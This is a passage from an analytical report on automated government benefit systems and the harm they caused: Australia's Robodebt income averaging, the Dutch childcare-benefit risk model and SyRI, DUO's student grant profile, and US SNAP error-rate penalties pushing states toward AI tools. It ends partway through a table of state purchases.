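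Another concern is that ETIAS will draw on databases that may be inaccurate. openDemocracy's *Travel authorization in the EU* makes this argument but gives no error rate. ETIAS has no results because it has not started. Once it does, Frontex must publish annual figures on automatic approvals, applications checked by the Central Unit, applications handled by national offices, and refusals by country.

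Outsiders could use these figures to make a rough estimate of false hits. If the Central Unit checked 60,000 applications and passed 25,000 to national offices, it cleared about 35,000. But the unit will pass on almost everyone who matches a risk indicator, so the estimate would mostly count people mistaken for someone else in the databases. To judge the screening rules, outsiders would also need Frontex to publish how many applicants matched each indicator and how many of those national officers approved.

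## Australia's welfare savings and Robodebt

The scheme that became known as Robodebt started as a savings measure in Australia's 2015 federal budget. From 2015 to 2019, the department that paid benefits used tax records to infer that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much, and demanded repayment from those who couldn't show otherwise. The scheme's software used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, and the central calculation had no basis in law.

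### Savings that depended on automation

The Liberal-National Coalition won the 2013 election promising to control the budget and reduce debt. The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In July 2014 the social services minister proposed a strategy for recovering money that people owed the government, including by matching data and moving cases online. Officials at Human Services devised Robodebt in this climate, according to the overview of the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which came from a public inquiry set up by a later government.

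Human Services sent the proposal to ministers on 12 February 2015. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on it. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March, as one of 51 social services proposals for that budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

The May budget included a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from checking 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. Officials estimated that those checks would save $1.1 billion gross, or about $1,270 per case. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year. At that rate, they would have needed 43 years to check them all, and five years of manual reviews at $1,270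 per case would have saved only about $127 million.

The savings figure determined how many people the department had to check, and only automation could make so many checks affordable. The government committed to that number before anyone had shown that the department could lawfully calculate debts without collecting evidence on each case. From then on, an official who raised the legal problem was also questioning a billion dollars of savings.

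The estimate was weak. A gap between tax records and declared income doesn't necessarily mean the department overpaid someone. Staff had already reviewed the files with the largest gaps for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

Human Services planned to automate Robodebt from the start, but the budget described the package only as improving fraud prevention, debt recovery and assessment. The legal problem was the calculation the program performed. Automation itself did not need a new law, because the Social Security (Administration) Act has let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions since 2001, as the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) notes.

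### How income averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. The tax office's figures came from employers, who could report a total for the whole year. Robodebt turned that total into fortnightly income as follows:

1. Human Services obtained the earnings that employers had reported for each recipient.
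2. Software compared them with the earnings the recipient had declared.
3. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient asking for an explanation online.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the gap or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the period the employer had given. This was often the full year.
5. If the averaged income in any fortnight was above the amount a person could earn before losing benefit, the software counted an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, and could add a 10% penalty.

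Consider someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 in total |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 | $13,000 in total |

This person truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits, but the software assumes $500 in every fortnight. Suppose, with invented rules, that a person can earn $150 a fortnight without losing benefit and then loses 50 cents for each extra dollar. The software will find an overpayment of $175 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,275 in all. With the penalty, the demand is $2,502.50, although the person owes nothing. In general, for someone who earned nothing while on benefits:

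false debt = *n* × *r* × (*A*/26 − *f*)

Here *n* is the number of fortnights on benefits, *A* is annual earnings, *f* is the amount a person can earn before the benefit is reduced, and *r* is the share of each further dollar that comes off the benefit.

Someone else might have earned $500 every fortnight of the year and hidden those earnings during the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. That person would have the same annual total but would really owe the $2,275. The tax record would be the same in both cases. Only payslips or an employer's payroll would show the difference, and the department had stopped collecting those itself.

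Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, pointed out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that it is especially inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

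Replying to the letter did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer and annual earnings because the figures were correct. The department didn't warn them that it would then average those earnings and send them a bill.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, a gap between the two sets of figures only gave staff a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, required the employer to provide exact pay details. The department had to find evidence of an overpayment before it claimed one. Under Robodebt, it treated the gap as a debt unless the recipient produced evidence against it, so even people who had claimed lawfully were given debts if they couldn't produce that evidence.

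Many people couldn't answer. The department was asking about earnings up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Former recipients had often moved, so letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the people it wrote to.

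Officials also deliberately made it harder to contact staff. They left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

After a limited release involving about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, as many cases as staff had previously reviewed in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens with recipients. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

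How much of the harm to blame on automation is debatable. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But in 2015 the department had run a manual version that also relied on tax data when people didn't respond. Staff who had to follow the averaging rule would have produced the same false debts, more slowly. Automation greatly increased the number of errors and removed the officers most likely to notice them. It also saved less labour than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

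### Warnings that failed to stop it

Lawyers inside the government identified the central flaw before Cabinet approved the scheme, and others repeated the warning for five years.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials told Cabinet that the scheme needed no legislation |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about false debts | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
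| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was lawful | Officials misled the Ombudsman, whose report then endorsed the calculations |
| From 2017 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts based only on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
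| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The government settled a court case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

The Cabinet submission did the most damage because later decisions relied on it. The February 2015 proposal to ministers had said that Social Services believed the law would have to change. Eleven days after Morrison approved further work, the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. It didn't mention averaging. Leaving averaging out spared the government a debate over a lawful version, which would have needed Parliament to rewrite, retrospectively, the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a change was certain to provoke opposition.

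The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people in March 2026 and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

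The Ombudsman's investigation failed because it depended on the departments it was investigating. Social Services first supplied a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers, citing no statute or case, said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely claimed that Human Services had since met the objection by letting people correct the tax data, an option that had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman could have questioned this more firmly, since letting people object doesn't make an averaged figure accurate. Instead, its April 2017 report gave ministers something to cite against their critics for the next two years.

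Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. A person who won at the tribunal's first level got their own case corrected, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and Human Services neither appealed against them nor changed its method. In early 2019, when a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government's lawyers advised that averaging her income could not establish it. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. A second challenge, by a recipient named Amato, ended in November 2019, when the government accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt.

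### Refunds, settlements and lost savings

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action over the scheme. The government then agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. It also wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, which probably includes the refunded debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who received a demand but had paid nothing.

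The government settled the class action in November 2020. News reports valued the settlement at $1.2 billion, but most of that was money recipients had already paid or had never owed. Compensation was $112 million. More than half of the recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. These are small sums for people who had dealt with debt collectors. The press had linked at least one suicide to the scheme by early 2017.

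A later class action, Knox, led the government to agree in September 2025 to pay a further $475 million. About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). A bill to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests passed on 17 September 2026, a week after it was introduced (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

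The scheme also failed as a savings measure. The government extended it to later tax years, and expected savings eventually reached $4.7 billion. The scheme actually saved $406 million and cost $971 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. If the savings figure does not already allow for costs, the government lost $565 million before paying any compensation.

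### Rules that would have caught Robodebt

Regulation that covered only AI could easily have missed Robodebt. The Royal Commission described the automation as "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and a program that divides a total by 26 does not learn from data. As rule-based software, it would fall outside both the EU's AI Act and the US inventory of AI uses. The Attorney-General's Department reports that most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government still uses relatively simple rules, so AI-only regulation would miss most of it. Regulation based on the effect of the decision, as in Canada's directive, would have been more likely to cover Robodebt.

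Requiring Parliament to authorise automation would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because the 2001 provision already authorised automation. The department counted 46 instances of federal legislation with such provisions, some without safeguards. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, explains that Senate committees check whether a bill would automate decisions that call for judgement. That check would not have applied to Robodebt, because officials avoided introducing a bill.

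Some of the most relevant of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations (2023) concern budgets. One is that every new spending or savings proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. The 2015 proposal contained such a statement, but it was false. Another is that departments attach any legal advice on the question. This would have been harder to get around, because ministers could have read the 2014 warning themselves. A third is that departments document the assumptions behind savings from compliance measures. The Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had made the changes to the budget process.

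The recommendations on automation itself were to consider:

- a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear way to seek review
- plain explanations on departmental websites of how each automated process works
- publication of business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts can check them
- a new or existing body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use

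Publishing the rules might have stopped Robodebt early, because a specialist doesn't need to see the software to know what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26. Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, recalled thinking that officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Publication would help less with an opaque machine learning model.

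### The unfinished law on automated decisions

The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but on automated decisions it had committed only to considering a legal framework and an audit body. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In its consultation paper, the department acknowledged that Robodebt had done considerable harm before complaints and court cases could stop it, so the options included safeguards before a system starts, while it is running and after each decision. In August 2025 the department was still promising only to use the feedback in developing the framework, according to its consultation page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*.

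In July 2026 the government again announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies, this time as part of a set of AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Presenting it this way could lead officials to write rules mainly for machine learning. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* had already argued that the framework should not be limited to AI.

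A narrower duty will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on this duty in May 2026 in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). Under such a rule, Human Services would have had to disclose that it used tax data, but it might not have had to explain that it averaged the data.

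Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a broader bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would ban unlawful automation, generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require a risk assessment before a system starts. It would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. A risk assessment before Robodebt started could have made a difference, but only if officials had described the calculation honestly. The bill was at its second reading when OPAX recorded its progress, and an independent's bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

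The welfare system still makes automated decisions. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for people on benefits. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly (Brookes, 2026, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*). The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

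## Dutch anti-fraud laws and risk scoring of families

Dutch politicians, like the Australian ministers behind Robodebt, counted on savings from reducing benefit fraud before anyone had worked out how to find it. Officials used two risk scoring systems in this period. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined records from many agencies to look for fraud in particular neighbourhoods, and a statute named it. The tax authority's model used machine learning to choose which benefit claims staff should check by hand. No statute mentioned that model, so it is the clearer case of indirect adoption. It also played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded large sums from tens of thousands of parents.

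### A savings target without a plan

The parties that formed the Dutch government in 2010 agreed to get tougher on fraud and budgeted for €180 million in savings. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament, explains how that figure was calculated. Government economists added 29,180 recorded cases of social assistance fraud to 27,000 breaches of the rules on unemployment, disability and sickness benefits. They multiplied the total by €3,200, the average benefit for three months.

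The result, €179.8 million, had little to do with what the government could save. The social assistance figure counted any breach of the duty to report information as fraud, even if the person did not mean to cheat. At least half of the money would have gone to insurance funds instead of the ministry's budget. Civil servants warned that the target would be hard to reach even with "draconian" penalties, but the social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, felt bound by the coalition agreement.

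The target included savings on childcare benefit. The tax authority expected to save €10 million a year on it, which was too little to meet the overall target. Under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's department, officials raised the figure to €25 million without showing how to achieve it.

A law that took effect in January 2013 allowed fines as large as the full amount a person had wrongly received. In November 2014 an appeal court ruled that fines must be proportionate. UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, offered to review all the fines it had imposed under the law. Lodewijk Asscher, then the social affairs minister, refused, partly because of the cost.

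Savings targets also led directly to risk scoring. In 2013 UWV promised net savings of €43 million from stricter checks, and the inquiry concluded that the agency introduced risk-based supervision because of this promise. The target also created a bad incentive. When the agency began to update people's income automatically, claimants had fewer chances to misreport it, which made the target harder to meet.

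### How the tax authority's model started

The Benefits Service is the branch of the tax authority that pays benefits towards rent, healthcare and childcare. It used to pay people in advance and check their claims later, which left many families with debts. In 2012 it began looking for a way to check claims before paying them, and it chose the consulting firm Deloitte to design one. Managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013.

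Five days later, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the Dutch benefits system. The report caused a political uproar, and on 25 April senior officials decided to speed up work on the model, which was already in development. Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of King Willem-Alexander's coronation. Nobody wrote a functional design or carried out a privacy assessment, which Deloitte assumed was the Benefits Service's job.

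That summer, the ministries responsible for childcare and rent benefits agreed to pay the Benefits Service €25 million a year for stricter supervision. In return, they expected the service to reduce benefit payments by at least as much. Between 2014 and 2016, the service hired about 100 people for new teams that mainly handled claims the model had selected. The teams found little fraud, so they earned back their cost by looking for mistakes.

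Nothing suggests that the politicians who set the 2010 target had a model in mind, so its adoption looks unintended. The Benefits Service might have used the model even without a target, since it already wanted earlier checks. But the target and the funding made the model more important and gave its users a reason to find errors.

### How the model learned and what it used

The model sorted claims in four steps:

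1. Experienced staff suggested indicators, meaning facts about a claim that they associated with mistakes.
2. A program compared these indicators with past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each indicator a weight.
3. The model scored new claims, and those with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check.
4. Staff could add the results of those checks to the data for the next round of training.

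Deloitte's model weighed all the indicators at once. The indicators for rent benefit included how often the claimant had moved, the floor area per person, and whether the rent was divisible by ten. Those for childcare benefit included income and whether the parent was single. For both benefits, the model gave a higher score to people without Dutch nationality.

The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number. The number shows the year the government issued it, so a number much younger than its holder usually belongs to an immigrant. Removing nationality would therefore have left a close substitute in the model.

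The Benefits Service had a lawful reason to record nationality, because people who aren't Dutch need a valid residence permit to qualify. That didn't justify treating foreigners with a permit as riskier. Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the Dutch data protection authority, told the inquiry that the distinction was irrelevant because claimants don't have to be Dutch.

Before the model went into use, nobody tested whether its indicators predicted errors or fraud. Deloitte warned in 2016 that the service was not retraining the model regularly and did not properly understand its scores. The finance ministry later gave the Tweede Kamer inquiry only two sets of training data, from 2014 and 2019, and none of the model's results. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model worked, so there is no reliable error rate for the model.

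Deloitte had designed the model to find claims likely to contain mistakes, but officials at the service used high scores as signs of possible fraud. A single mother who works irregular hours is more likely to misjudge her childcare needs, which is not evidence of dishonesty.

The inquiry found that the model reinforced itself because nobody corrected for the same groups being selected repeatedly. As in the ETIAS example, closer checks on one group, such as single parents, would uncover more of that group's mistakes and make the group look riskier in the next round of training.

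### Why poor families faced more checks

The Benefits Service also used a simple rule, known as "high benefit, high risk", which picked out anyone claiming more than €20,000 a year. Officials had borrowed the idea from checks on business taxes. It worked badly for childcare benefit because the benefit covers the largest share of costs for the poorest parents.

In 2019 the service gave an advisory committee figures on the people it had selected. They compare the highest-ranked group with other claimants.

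| Characteristic | Highest-ranked group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Family income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Home in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| No Dutch nationality (calculated) | 21.2% | 4.5% |

These gaps reflect more than any bias in the model. Low earners with many hours of childcare receive the highest benefits, so even the €20,000 rule would produce a similar pattern. The government accepted that this explained part of the overrepresentation but said it could not rule out bias in the model.

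In 2018, managers saw that they would miss that year's €25 million target, so they ordered 2,000 extra checks on the highest benefits, which meant checking people with low incomes. They took staff from the department that handled objections, which in December postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay helped the service meet its target because it postponed refunds to parents whose objections were justified.

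### How a small error became a ruinous debt

A risk flag only led to a check by an official. The size of the debt depended on how the Benefits Service applied the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the service took away her benefit for the whole year.

Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €20,000. The benefit covers 90%, or €18,000, and she must pay the other €2,000. She can prove that she paid only €1,500 of it.

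| | Proportionate rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the service accepts | €19,500 | €0 |
| Benefit she may keep | €17,550 | €0 |
| Amount she must repay | €450 | €18,000 |

The same gap in her records produces a debt 40 times as large under the all-or-nothing rule. Someone on a low income could not repay €18,000 quickly, and the service refused standard payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. It could also stop current payments while it investigated, so parents lost their childcare and sometimes their jobs. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

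### How much harm came from the model

The repayment rule probably did more damage than the model. The first large demands for repayment date from 2008 to 2010, at least three years before the model existed. Many later victims came to the service's attention when officials investigated a childcare agency and treated all of its customers as suspects. The team behind these investigations used the model's scores to supplement reports it had already received, but not to choose its cases.

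If the service had kept the model and used a proportionate rule, it would still have checked single mothers and foreigners unfairly often, but most of those with minor gaps in their records would have owed hundreds of euros instead of their whole benefit. If it had kept the all-or-nothing rule and chosen claims at random, it would still have ruined families, but they would have been spread more evenly across the population.

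The model still contributed to the harm. It directed checks towards the people a mistake would hurt most, and the service shared its scores with fraud investigators who had little reason to trust them. It also generated work for teams that had to recover their own costs. The missing records make it impossible to know how many of the affected families the model selected. The claims that an algorithm caused the scandal and that it was only an administrative tool are therefore both too strong.

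### Inquiries, fines and compensation

Parliament's first inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and resigned over it in January 2021. The second inquiry, in 2024, spread the blame more widely, finding that ministers and parliament had made bad laws, officials had broken the law, and judges had failed to protect people. It also warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

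In 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations:

- keeping the dual nationality of Dutch citizens in the benefits system until 2020
- using nationality in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018
- using nationality to look for organised fraud until February 2019

The authority considered the second and third discriminatory. In January 2020 the benefits system still listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens. In 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another and came after the practices had ended.

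An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner criticised the funding arrangement. It pointed out that an official who topped up his salary from the fines he imposed would be corrupt, and called funding a whole agency in a similar way a form of "moral corruption".

Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone came to over €1.2 billion. That is almost 50 times the €25 million a year that the Benefits Service was supposed to save. Many victims lost more than €30,000 and have waited years for an assessment of their full losses.

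### What SyRI did

SyRI grew out of a collaboration against fraud that welfare agencies, the tax authority, municipalities and the police began in 2003. Later projects matched their records. In one, officials compared the water use of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their reported living arrangements, according to The Hague District Court (2020). The data protection authority objected to this project and to a later system, partly because officials had not secured the data properly or told people about it.

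Municipalities wanted to continue the data matching. In 2011 they complained to the social affairs ministry that privacy law made it hard to detect fraud, and an official told the 2024 inquiry that they had too few staff to check so many people. The government responded with a law authorising the matching, which took effect in January 2014. The law mentions SyRI by name, so SyRI, like ETIAS, falls outside the definition of indirect adoption. But naming the system did not lead to much scrutiny. Parliament passed the law without a debate, although the Council of State and the data protection authority both criticised how much data the government could use.

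A project began when several agencies asked the social affairs minister for permission to use SyRI. They sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes and combined the files. Its software gave points for unlikely combinations of facts. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then reviewed everyone above a set score, removed obvious false positives and passed the rest to a local team for investigation.

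The indicators for neighbourhood projects in 2018 included the following:

| Indicator | Points | What officials suspected |
|---|---|---|
| A single parent on social assistance has no child registered at the address | 100 | The parent receives too much benefit |
| A person has had social assistance for at least five years without claiming certain extra help | 100 | The person has another income |
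| A single person on benefits uses less than 12 cubic metres of water a year | 50 | The person lives elsewhere |
| A brother and sister over 30 share an address | 50 | One of them lives elsewhere |
| A person pays tax on three or more dogs | 20 | The person has another income |

Some of these indicators are reasonable grounds for asking questions. Twelve cubic metres a year is about 33 litres a day, which is very little for someone living at home. The second indicator is much worse. The ministry admitted in its own notes that the person might be living in severe poverty and not using the help available, so the indicator could give someone 100 points for claiming less than they were entitled to.

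Officials used SyRI in five projects after the law took effect, and none led to enforcement. They had used its predecessor 17 times between 2011 and 2014, before it had a legal basis.

### The 2020 judgment

Civil liberties groups, a national council representing benefit recipients and a trade union challenged the SyRI law before a court in The Hague. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on people's privacy.

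The main reason was secrecy. The law allowed officials to use 17 broad categories of data, including tax, debt and health insurance records, but did not specify which facts could justify a high score. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The government withheld the risk model even from the judges. Without this information, the court could not check whether the intrusion was necessary.

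The state feared that fraudsters would use details of the method to avoid detection. The French family benefits agency took a similar view when it refused to release its scoring code, according to Mark and Morison. The concern is partly valid, since a person who knows that low water use is an indicator can leave a tap running. But it doesn't justify keeping the whole method from a court, which could have examined it in private.

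The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because officials had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The software might have unintentionally linked fraud to low income or an immigration background, but the court lacked the information to determine whether it had. It also criticised the state for not assessing the privacy risks of each project.

The judgment did not ban risk scoring, or even a new version of SyRI. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that other systems might survive a challenge if the state were more open about them, and that the ruling has few formal consequences for them because it concerned only the SyRI law. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, which was easy to give up because it had found so little fraud. In 2024 parliament approved a broader law on data sharing between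 public bodies, despite objections from critics who saw it as SyRI's successor.

### The algorithm register

In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, where agencies describe a system's purpose, data and legal basis. The register covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, so both SyRI and the tax authority's model would have belonged in it.

No law required agencies to fill in the register when it opened, and many did not. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that only 5% were in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. In a 2022 audit, the court examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six did not meet basic requirements, for example on bias or security.

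Even a complete register would have limited value if the entries were vague. An entry listing "claim characteristics" as the Benefits Service's basis for selecting files would not have revealed the use of nationality. Outsiders did not learn that people could score risk points for not claiming help until the SyRI indicators became public in 2023, after a freedom of information request.

### Discriminatory checks on student grants

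A third system, which checked student grants, ran until June 2023, more than three years after the SyRI judgment. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check, and inspectors then visited homes and questioned neighbours. Students who could not prove where they lived might have to repay the extra grant and pay a fine.

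DUO's profile used the student's type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents received higher scores. The profile did not use ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often take vocational courses and live close to their families, so DUO checked them more often.

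Journalists reported in 2023 that almost all the students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The education minister stopped use of the profile. After an outside investigation, he apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. The data protection authority concluded later that year that the profile was discriminatory and unlawful, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

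The profile was simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, and anyone who compared the students it selected with a random sample could have found the problem. DUO had no such comparison when it started. The government repaid students without requiring proof that they had lived at the address, because DUO's selection method had made the evidence from the checks unusable.

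## Error penalties and work requirements in US benefits

The US budget law of July 2025, Public Law 119-21, gave states a financial reason to look for mistakes in benefit claims, much as the Dutch funding deal did for the Benefits Service. One clause makes a state pay part of the cost of food aid if its payments contain too many errors. Another requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer, and states to check that they do. Neither clause mentions AI, but by late 2026 several states had bought AI tools to find errors in food aid. The systems states were preparing for Medicaid relied mostly on matching records.

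### The penalty for errors in food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps about 36 million people buy groceries. States decide who qualifies, but the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). From October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028, each state's share of that cost will depend on its payment error rate, under Section 10105 of *Public Law 119–21* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together as a percentage of benefits.

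| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost to a state with $1 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

A state that cuts its error rate from 8% to below 6% saves $100 million a year. Going from 6.1% to 5.9% requires correcting only $2 million of errors but saves $50 million. For a state at 6.1%, the expected savings from a $1 million tool cover its price within a year if the tool raises the chance of getting below 6% by two percentage points. The state can therefore have good reason to buy software that probably won't get it below the threshold.

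Most states could face new costs because of their SNAP error rates. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake), a Newsweek article that draws on an investigation by Proof News. Only nine states had rates low enough to be sure of owing nothing, according to *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report.

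The law also makes staff more expensive for states. From October 2026 the federal government pays 25% of a state's cost of running SNAP instead of 50%, so a caseworker who costs $80,000 a year costs the state $60,000 instead of $40,000. The cut also applies to spending on error reduction, according to *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cost shift. But a $1 million tool costs about as much as 12 caseworkers for one year, and a supplier can promise that the tool will review every case.

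Some of this spending comes too late to affect the first bills. For fiscal 2028, a state can use its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or 2026. After that, the law uses the rate from three years earlier. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so a tool first used after that date can't lower a state's share before October 2029.

### People the error rate leaves out

SNAP's main error rate covers payments to people who receive benefits. Wrongful refusals are counted in a separate measure that doesn't affect what the state owes. A state can therefore improve its rate by losing the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate.

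Suppose 100,000 households receive equal benefits. Errors come to 40% of benefits for the 10,000 households whose earnings change from week to week, and 5% for the rest. The overall error rate is 8.5%, which puts the state's share of benefit costs at 10%. If extra paperwork requirements drive away half of the households with irregular earnings, the error rate falls to 6.8% and the state's share drops to 5%, even though payments to the remaining households are no more accurate.

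CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that the law pushes states to put payment accuracy first, and notes that most errors are unintentional and that administrators often make them. In *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rachidi (2026) replies that improper payments harm low-income households most. That is a fair point, since underpayments leave families short of money for food and overpayments can leave them with debts. But it is an argument for measuring errors, and it would be stronger if the penalty also counted wrongful refusals.

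The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, even though unemployment rose slightly (Corinth 2026, *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*). The law that introduced the error penalty also tightened SNAP's work rules and made some refugees ineligible, so the fall doesn't show how many people left because of the penalty. It is even weaker evidence of the effect of software, which few states were using by then.

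### What states have bought

Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems. Blake covers four states in detail, and an ArcaMax news story describes New York City's tool.

| Place | Tool | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with written rules to review cases before approval | In use by March 2026 | 17,500 reviews in three months, with $150,000 in potential errors |
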